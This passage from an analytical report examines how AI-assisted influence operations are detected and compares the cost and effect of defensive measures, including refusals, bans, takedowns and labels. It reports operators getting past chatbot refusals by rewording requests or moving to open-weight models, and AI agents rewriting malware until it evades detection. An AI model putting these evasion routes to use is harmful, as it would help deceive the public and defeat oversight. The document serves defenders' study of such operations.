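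Varying the words doesn't remove the shared message. Investigators can use software that converts each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how close the lists are, with 1 as the closest match. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the operators' posts scored about 0.9 even though the agents wrote them separately. An operator could lower the score by having personas talk mostly about football or cooking, but then fewer posts would serve the campaign.

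A high score doesn't prove deception, because volunteers for a real candidate also repeat slogans. The simulation included no organised group of honest supporters, so it can't show how often this method would wrongly flag them.

Detection is probably hardest in languages for which AI developers have little text. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that models make more linguistic and cultural mistakes in many African languages, which can expose a fake persona. But the shortage of text also weakens moderation and fact-checking tools in those languages, so an operator who hires a local editor to correct the mistakes may have the advantage.

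Heavy use of a commercial model also creates new evidence for investigators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes suspected North Korean workers who used ChatGPT at every step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. ChatGPT probably made them more efficient, but it also let investigators see the whole process. An influence operator who plans, writes and reports through one account creates a similar record.

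The shortcuts that save labour are often the easiest to recognise. A doctrine file repeated almost word for word in hundreds of sessions and a regular request for 50 tweets are both distinctive patterns. The three groups of Iranian users took care to hide their location, but they repeatedly named their institutions in conversation and put official branding in their documents. In the UAE operation, accounts posted nearly identical graphics under one hashtag on 4 June 2026, which undid much of the benefit of having 300 separate personas.

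Companies can also share what they notice with one another. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan activity after noticing a banned user trying to return to its own service. Operators who run open-weight models privately avoid this monitoring by AI companies, but their accounts and posts may still look coordinated.

### Why internal reports overstate success

Operators also use AI to report on their work to superiors and clients. The operators of "Dark Clark", the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center in Latin America, used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. It still placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first it had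 disrupted at that level.

An operation's internal report may be accurate about its work but misleading about its results. In "Sneer Review", an operation probably based in China, users had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they had built and run the network. OpenAI found that the accounts' behaviour closely matched the review. The public response was much harder to judge because the operators had produced a good deal of it themselves.

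One of their TikTok videos attacked the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The operators used ChatGPT to generate 220 comments about it, and the video displayed 199 comments, so most of the apparent discussion was probably their own. Two of the network's videos had 25,000 likes between them, but OpenAI could not tell how many came from real people. It gave the operation a low Category Three rating, assuming the figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if they were not.

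A commercial agency has another reason to count such activity as success, since it has services to sell. "High Five" was a campaign for the Philippine president, Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, that OpenAI connected to a marketing company called Comm&Sense. Its operators used ChatGPT to write comments and then to prepare statistics and sales pitches about the campaign. None of the comments OpenAI found had received more than single-digit likes, shares or replies. The operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets, but on one post they wrote only a few hundred of the 23,000 comments.

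Unreliable figures also make it harder to learn what works. Suppose one post gets 500 likes, 450 of them from the operation's own accounts, and another gets 200, 50 of them from those accounts. The first looks better in a report, but the second attracted three times as many outsiders, so an operator relying on the totals could copy the less successful post.

AI agents can make the same mistake. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, one agent's stated reason to re-share a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. A swarm that optimised for total engagement could therefore repeat whatever its own members had promoted. Operators know which accounts they control, so they could subtract those accounts' activity before comparing posts, but an agency that charges clients for visible engagement has little reason to do so.

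## Where defenders can interrupt an operation most cheaply

AI companies can refuse an operator's requests, platforms can remove its accounts, web hosts can take down its sites, and editors can check who wrote an article. All of these defenders have limited staff, so they need to know which actions hurt the operator most for the staff time they take.

### The test for a cheap intervention

A cheap intervention costs the defender little, makes the operator lose a lot, is hard to get round, and does little harm to legitimate speech. Displacement, an operator's move to another tool, platform or method, limits how much the operator loses. An operator can either replace what a defender has blocked or do without it, and will presumably choose whichever costs less:

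operator's loss = the smaller of the cost of replacing what was blocked and the benefit it would have brought

If a platform removes 100 new X accounts, the operator can verify replacements for about $10. Replacing 100 Instagram accounts that have followers and a history would cost nearly $30,000 at the median asking price. Investigators might need the same few days to find either set, in which case removing the Instagram accounts would cost the operator about 3,000 times as much for the same spending on investigation.

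Defenders need to assess harm to legitimate speech separately from the effects on themselves and on operators, because it falls on other people. A platform could do huge damage to operators by closing every account less than a year old, but it would also silence millions of honest new users.

The stage where AI helps most may be a poor place for defenders to act. AI makes posts cheap to write, so deleted posts are also cheap to replace. At 12 cents a post, the cost in the worked example of Musser's model, an operator can replace 10,000 deleted posts for $1,200. AI models are also easy to replace. In the earlier illustration, AI cut an operation's work from 100 hours a week to 64 by making writing ten times faster. If one company bans the operator and the next-best model makes writing only eight times faster, the total rises to just 65 hours.

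AI does little to help an operator build an audience, and replacing a lost one may take months or years. Defenders can also disrupt an operation by acting where AI helps most, if the operator has no alternative. For example, an operator who speaks no Farsi and can't pay a translator would lose a whole Farsi campaign if cut off from every suitable model.

### Four steps at which defenders can act

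*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) divides the use of language models for propaganda into four steps. The paper grew out of a 2021 workshop of 30 experts on AI and disinformation.

| Step | What the operator needs | Example of an intervention | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that writes realistic text | Developers make its output easier to detect | Technically hard, and developers would have to coordinate |
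| Model access | Reliable use of that model | AI companies tighten their usage rules | Stricter rules can hurt legitimate uses |
| Dissemination | A way to distribute the text | Platforms demand proof that a person is posting | Determined operators can often pass the tests |
| Belief formation | An audience that the text can influence | Schools and other institutions teach media literacy | People may also lose trust in accurate material |

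Defenders can judge each intervention by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it. Social feasibility covers law, politics and incentives, including whether one organisation can act without waiting for others. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship and bias, and impact is how much the intervention would reduce the threat. These criteria often conflict. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would greatly reduce the threat, but nobody could do it, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

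Defenders can now do little to interrupt an operation at the first step, when the model is built. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the most reliable safeguard would be not to build large language models at all, which they considered extremely unlikely. Developers have since released many capable open-weight models, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What researchers knew in 2024

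Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, reviewed the evidence on ten kinds of intervention for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They found none that was well studied, very effective and easy to scale. Their summary, *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively*, rates all ten, including these five:

| Intervention | How much researchers know | Effectiveness | Ease of scaling |
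|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labels on social media | Modest | Modest | Easy |
| Removing networks of inauthentic accounts | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Sanctions, indictments, cyber operations and media bans | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Media literacy education | Significant | Significant | Difficult |

The ratings are the reviewers' judgements. Each combines several factors, so an intervention that works well for a short time can get the same rating as one that works slightly for years.

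The review also notes that the benefit of any interruption depends on how much damage the operation would have done. Stopping an operation that nobody reads gains little, even if it takes few resources. Bateman and Jackson cite a survey of the research that found only one rigorous study of whether foreign operations on social media sway voters, and that study found no effect.

None of the ten categories covers AI companies' refusals and bans or the sources chatbots use. Newer evidence fills part of that gap, and researchers now have much better data on the price of accounts.

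### Refusals and account bans by AI companies

A refusal costs an AI company almost nothing once it has trained the model, but it usually causes the operator little trouble. After ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently had it running within about two weeks. When Claude refused requests from the developers of the Malaysian election platform, they proposed milder wording. Such cases involve only operators who persisted, so they can't show how many people gave up after the first refusal.

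Broad refusals would also hurt the many people who want a one-sided argument for honest reasons. The harm is smaller when a model refuses only requests that reveal the deception, such as an instruction to write as 50 different citizens.

A ban goes further because it ends all of an account's work, including translation, coding and reports. But the operator still loses little if it has spare accounts, as the one in Bangladesh did, or can switch to a slightly worse open-weight model. For an operator that can switch models, Musser's upper limit on the cost added by monitoring works out to about 7 cents a post, or less than $4 for 50 tweets.

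Bans are probably more useful early, because an AI company can sometimes detect an operation before it has an audience. The Malaysian platform and the French agency LKM had both reached only Category Two when Anthropic stopped them. Early detection may have kept them from spreading further, or they may never have found an audience anyway.

Finding misuse takes up investigators' time at AI companies. It also reduces honest users' privacy, because a company can find it only by examining what people type.

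### Displacement to open-weight models

Open-weight models sharply limit what any AI company can achieve alone. OpenAI predicted in its summary of the 2023 paper that propagandists would turn to open-source alternatives even if companies kept the best models private. Some have, including the Russian network CopyCop and, according to a user OpenAI banned, Chinese police teams.

Switching models probably reduces the quality of written propaganda only slightly, because even GPT-3, released in 2020, came close to human propagandists. It probably reduces quality more for demanding work, such as programming a platform that manages a thousand accounts.

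Yet many operators still use monitored services, presumably for convenience. Ukraine's 2017 ban on the Russian social network VKontakte is a loose parallel. Bateman and Jackson cite a study which found that the ban reduced activity even among pro-Russian users, although they could easily get round it. A paid operator has a stronger motive to switch than a casual user does, but running a large model also takes suitable hardware and someone to maintain it.

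AI may also make displacement faster. Anthropic describes Russian hackers whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it passed. The company concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. An influence operator could use the same approach to rebuild a fake news site with a new name and design after each removal, although its old readers would not automatically follow.

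### What defenders learn from a monitored service

Banning an operator can deprive the AI company of information, because the company can't see what the operator does after moving to a private model. OpenAI got the status reports on China's "cyber special operations" from a single ChatGPT account, and no outside researcher could have got them by watching social media.

This gives a company some reason to watch an account for a while before banning it. But while the company watches, its own model keeps helping the operation. Waiting makes the most sense when the operator is still planning or has a negligible audience, and the least when the operator is threatening or impersonating a real person.

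Sharing leads lets other companies act on the same discovery. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operation made it harder for the operator to evade a ban by switching AI providers. Platforms and AI companies also see different parts of an operation. Meta and OpenAI, for instance, both linked the International Burke Institute to Russia.

Sharing a list of domains or account names takes little time and can lead to action on several services at once, so it may require less effort than any other measure available to these companies. It also spreads mistakes. If the first company wrongly accuses a real activist, that person could lose several accounts instead of one.

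### Phone numbers and takedowns on platforms

Platforms can make new accounts more expensive to create by rejecting cheap virtual phone numbers, which forces operators to buy physical SIM cards or pay for many failed attempts.

Governments can also raise the price of verifying accounts, for example by requiring photo identification for SIM cards, as Japan does. If British verifications cost as much as Japanese ones, the price of 1,000 accounts would rise from about $100 to $4,930. That might deter one person working alone, but it is unlikely to deter a state agency with 300 staff. Identification rules also burden everyone who buys a SIM card and make it harder to speak anonymously.

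National rules are weak mainly because most platforms accept numbers from any country. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors suspended Russian verifications but kept selling those from elsewhere. National rules should work better for WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign number looks suspicious. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and University of Cambridge researchers say their price index can track the law's effects once it is in force.

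Takedowns remove accounts after they have opened. In the NATO centre's test, platforms removed half of the fake accounts within five weeks. Those accounts were cheap, so their removal is weak evidence of how a platform would affect a patient operator.

Companies' own evidence on whether takedowns work is mixed. Facebook said in 2021 that it had made operations less effective and pushed them onto less popular platforms. A leaked outside review of Twitter from the same year found that the company couldn't measure its effect on operations, and Twitter's staff apparently believed that adversaries adapted quickly. American intelligence agencies concluded that action by companies and law enforcement had probably pushed the Internet Research Agency into new, short-lived tactics in 2020. Bateman and Jackson, who collected these assessments, report that Facebook had "hundreds" of full-time policy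 experts on foreign operations and misinformation. Twitter had far fewer, and one employee thought it would take two years to build a team that could make operations harder for adversaries.

Choosing the right accounts can save much of this effort. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) simulated takedowns among 178 coordinated accounts that had shared 12 misleading posts a total of 237 times. Removing the nine most active accounts eliminated about 44 of those shares (18.6%), and removing the next 21 eliminated only about 44 more. The simulation assumes that the operator doesn't replace the accounts and that the platform already knows which posts are misleading. Without a list of those posts, the removals were much less precise.

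AI can reword posts, so platforms have good reason to look for traces that don't depend on wording, such as the software an operator uses to post through many accounts. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, studied 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. Knowing which app each account used improved detection modestly but consistently. X has since removed that information from public view, so outside researchers have lost a source of evidence that was nearly free.

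Operations also leave traces in their posting schedules. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) describes models that look for regular posting patterns and ignore content. The cross-platform evidence comes from one operation, the Internet Research Agency's, and from only 96 of the 944 accounts that Reddit had named. The paper warns that ordinary institutions keep similar hours, so a careless platform could mistake a charity's press office for an influence operation.

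### Hosts, domains and vendors

A fake news network may run 70 sites with different names and designs from a single hosting account, as LKM did. If the host closes that account, every site goes offline at once. The operator can restore the sites elsewhere from copies, but old links may break and search engines may have to find the pages again.

The best measurements come from another kind of online crime, "booters", which are services that customers pay to overload other people's websites with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied police action against them. In December 2022, authorities seized the domains of 48 booters. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never came back. After a second wave of seizures in May 2023, operators were quicker to get new domains working, which suggests they had prepared.

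Influence operations may recover from shutdowns better than booters do. A booter's owner risks prison and loses paying customers during a shutdown, whereas a government can keep funding its operators for years. Doppelganger's operators, for example, replaced their blocked domains with hundreds of new ones. But commercial firms such as LKM also have customers, and owners who may fear the law. Bateman and Jackson think sanctions might deter some individuals and contractors, but they found little evidence that sanctions deter states.

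Defenders can act with less effort where a few suppliers dominate a market. One registrar had sold 40 of the 49 domains in the first wave, so its cooperation could affect most of the market. A few large vendors also account for much of the trade in phone verifications, although their customers could switch to smaller ones.

Governments have tried more forceful measures. Before the 2018 US midterms, American military hackers disrupted the Internet Research Agency's internet access, and its staff complained to their system administrators. One defence official said the aim was to "inject a little friction". Media bans pose a greater risk to legitimate speech. After Western countries banned RT in 2022, Russia blocked the BBC and Voice of America, cutting Russians off from other accounts of the war.

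### Checks by editors and chatbots

"No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" reached Category Four because real news outlets published their articles, so an editor who rejects a fake contributor can set an operation back more than a platform that deletes its Facebook page. For a simple check, the editor can search for the writer's earlier work, ask for a short video call, and contact the university or institute named in the biography.

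"Bogus Bylines" gives a rough idea of how much time defenders would need. If each of its 12 outlets had checked all seven invented journalists once, at an assumed 20 minutes per check, the 84 checks would have taken 28 hours and might have stopped almost 100 stories.

This estimate leaves out the work of checking honest contributors. It also assumes that the checks work, but a deepfake or a hired actor could pass a video call. Operators could also hire real freelancers, as PeaceData did, or pay a site that doesn't care who wrote the article. These alternatives cost more and involve people who might expose the operation. The main risk to legitimate speech is that editors reject unknown writers or dissidents who need a pseudonym, so an outlet should be able to verify a writer privately and still publish under another name.

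Chatbots select sources too, and their developers can block known propaganda sites from search results. But in a small test by the Global Disinformation Index, about as many answers agreed with the false claims when these sites were blocked as when they weren't. Blocking a site doesn't remove its claims from other pages that have repeated them.

A better approach for new rumours might be for chatbots to tell users when no established outlet has confirmed a claim. This would have suited the false accusation against James Talarico, which Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated about a day after it appeared. It needs no list of banned sites and hides nothing from users. But it could make true reports from small local outlets look doubtful, and in some places no established outlet is free to report.

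### Provenance marks and labels

Provenance marks record where content came from. One method attaches a signed record to a picture or video, showing what device or software made it. Another hides a statistical pattern in an AI model's output. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly changed as little as 1% of an image model's training data and could then recognise the pictures it produced. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that this would work for single social media posts, because a short text has little room for a hidden pattern.

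Operators can avoid such marks by using a model that doesn't add them. Provenance therefore helps honest publishers prove that their material is genuine more than it helps defenders catch fakes. Its value depends on how many publishers adopt it. Many genuine pictures will carry no record, so a platform can't treat a missing record as evidence of deception.

Labels give users information about a post or an account. Bateman and Jackson found good evidence that people are less likely to believe and share content labeled false or untrustworthy. Large, assertive labels work best, while cautious or generic ones often have no effect. Labeling something only as AI-written may be less useful, since earlier research found that AI labels did not make messages less persuasive.

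Labels can also expose accounts that misrepresent their location. X now displays accounts' locations, and *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that this made such accounts less active. The measure costs little because software can apply it to everyone. However, the University of Cambridge notes that many vendors sell ways to get around it. A location label can also mislead readers about an exile, or endanger someone who has reason to hide where they live.

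### Prebunking and fact-checking

Fact-checking has stronger research support than any other measure aimed at people's beliefs. It often corrects a specific false belief and seldom strengthens it. But someone who accepts that a story about a politician is false may still support or oppose that politician as much as before.

Fact-checking is also slow compared with inventing a story. Lead Stories published its check of the Talarico videos the day after they appeared, which is fast for human reporters, but the videos already had more than 850,000 views. A published check can still help later by giving search engines and chatbots a reliable source to find.

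Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Long-standing psychological research suggests that people resist persuasion better when they expect it. Bateman and Jackson think early warnings by national leaders are probably the most potent tool of statecraft against influence operations, although the evidence is indirect. The US government did this in 2022 when it released intelligence about possible Russian pretexts for invading Ukraine. A warning costs little, but it can backfire by making a feeble operation look powerful, an impression the Internet Research Agency tried to create of its own work in 2018.

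Platforms could also ask users to pause before sharing. In the study by Loth and colleagues, people judging whether news was real or fake were right in 74.1% of slower answers and 67.3% of faster ones. People who answer slowly may just be more careful, so a platform would have to test whether asking users to pause improves accuracy. Loth and colleagues also present their proposed interventions as ideas to test.

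### AI as a help to defenders

Defenders can use AI to reduce their own labour on tasks such as tagging incidents in DISARM, which takes trained analysts a long time. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Toledano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does part of this work. An agent picks a DISARM technique, such as flooding a discussion with posts, and works out what traces it would leave. It then writes database queries to find those traces and scores the evidence from 0 to 10, with 7 as a pass. After up to 15 rounds, the system breaks its findings into single claims and tests each one against accounts that people have labelled as fake or genuine.

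The researchers tried it on a Chinese campaign on X and a Russian one on Telegram before Moldova's 2025 election, and report that it lets analysts handle much more material. But the labels only mark which accounts are fake, so the automatic check can show that a pattern distinguishes fake accounts from real ones, while a person still has to decide whether the DISARM code fits. A new operation may have no labels to test against.

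Accuracy figures also depend heavily on the data. About 95% of the posts in the Chinese dataset came from the operation, so a program that labeled every post fake would be right 95% of the time. In the Moldovan dataset, only 584 of 30,297 accounts were bots. A detector that found all 584 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 297 real people, about a third of its total. Automatically removing the flagged accounts would seriously harm legitimate speech, but an analyst could use the same list as a starting point.

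Machine-readable codes also make findings easier to share. Sánchez González, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente (2025), in *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence*, converted more than 100 DISARM-coded incidents into a format that security teams already use and passed them between systems. This shows that the exchange works technically, but not that it helps anyone stop an operation sooner. DISARM's list of countermeasures also remains largely untested.

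### Weaker federal coordination in the United States

Governments can give platforms leads that no company could find alone, because intelligence agencies can intercept an operator's private communications. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also warned state election officials about foreign threats and helped them rehearse their response to a sudden disinformation campaign.

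Much of that system weakened in 2025. *America Exposed* (2025), by the American political reform group Issue One, lists cuts at CISA, the disbanding of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the closure of the State Department office that countered foreign information manipulation. According to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025), CISA was largely absent from that November's elections in several states. Three state officials later told reporters that CISA had stopped providing election-focused cybersecurity support, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

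The problem continued into the midterm campaign. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 14 October that cooperation between the federal government, states and industry was weakening. Six days later, senior Democrats in Congress urged platforms and AI developers to strengthen their own safeguards (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants federal agencies to resume alerting platforms, and wants companies to publish regular reports on foreign operations.

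How much damage the cuts did is unclear. Private groups traced the Talarico videos to a Russian campaign through their own research, so they can do part of this work. But they can't supply intercepted messages, and a state election office can't easily judge which outside warnings to trust. Once an agency has the intelligence, issuing a warning takes very little effort, so restoring this channel looks worthwhile even if it stops only a few operations.

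### The interventions compared

Entries marked with an asterisk are judgements. The others rest on a measurement, a calculation or a documented case, but they measure different things, so they don't give a ranking.

| Intervention | Defender's cost | Operator's loss | Ease of displacement | Harm to legitimate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | Very low per request* | Small: the campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead | Easy: operators can switch to open-weight models* | Moderate if broad, low if limited to open deception* |
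| Bans by AI companies | Skilled investigators' time* | At most about 7 cents a post in Musser's example | Easy for text, harder for complex software* | Low for speech, but some loss of privacy* |
| Sharing leads | Low* | Loss of several services at once* | Moderate: open-weight models remain* | Low, but mistakes spread* |
| Phone verification | Low for platforms* | 8 cents to $4.93 per account, on average, in the countries compared | Easy, except on messaging apps* | Moderate where rules end anonymity* |
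| Platform takedowns | Facebook had "hundreds" of experts, who also covered misinformation | About 10 cents for a new X account, $298 for an established Instagram one | Easy for new accounts, hard for popular ones* | Moderate: errors hit real users* |
| Hosts, domains and vendors | Legal and police work* | 23 of 48 seized booters never returned | Half of those that returned did so within 19 hours | Low for fake sites, high for media bans* |
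| Editors' checks | About 20 minutes per new writer* | Access to an outlet's readers* | Moderate: paid placement or real freelancers* | Low if editors allow pseudonyms* |
| Source filtering in chatbots | Low, plus upkeep of a list* | Suspect sites in 1 of 34 answers instead of 30 | Easy once claims reach other pages* | Moderate: lists can exclude honest outlets* |
| Provenance marks | High: many companies must coordinate* | Small at present* | Easy: use a model without marks* | Low, unless platforms distrust unmarked content* |
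| Labels | Low* | Less belief and sharing when labels are prominent | Moderate: vendors sell ways round location labels* | Low to moderate* |
| Prebunking and fact-checking | Low for a warning, high for each fact-check* | Fewer people believe the specific claim | Easy: invent another claim* | Low* |
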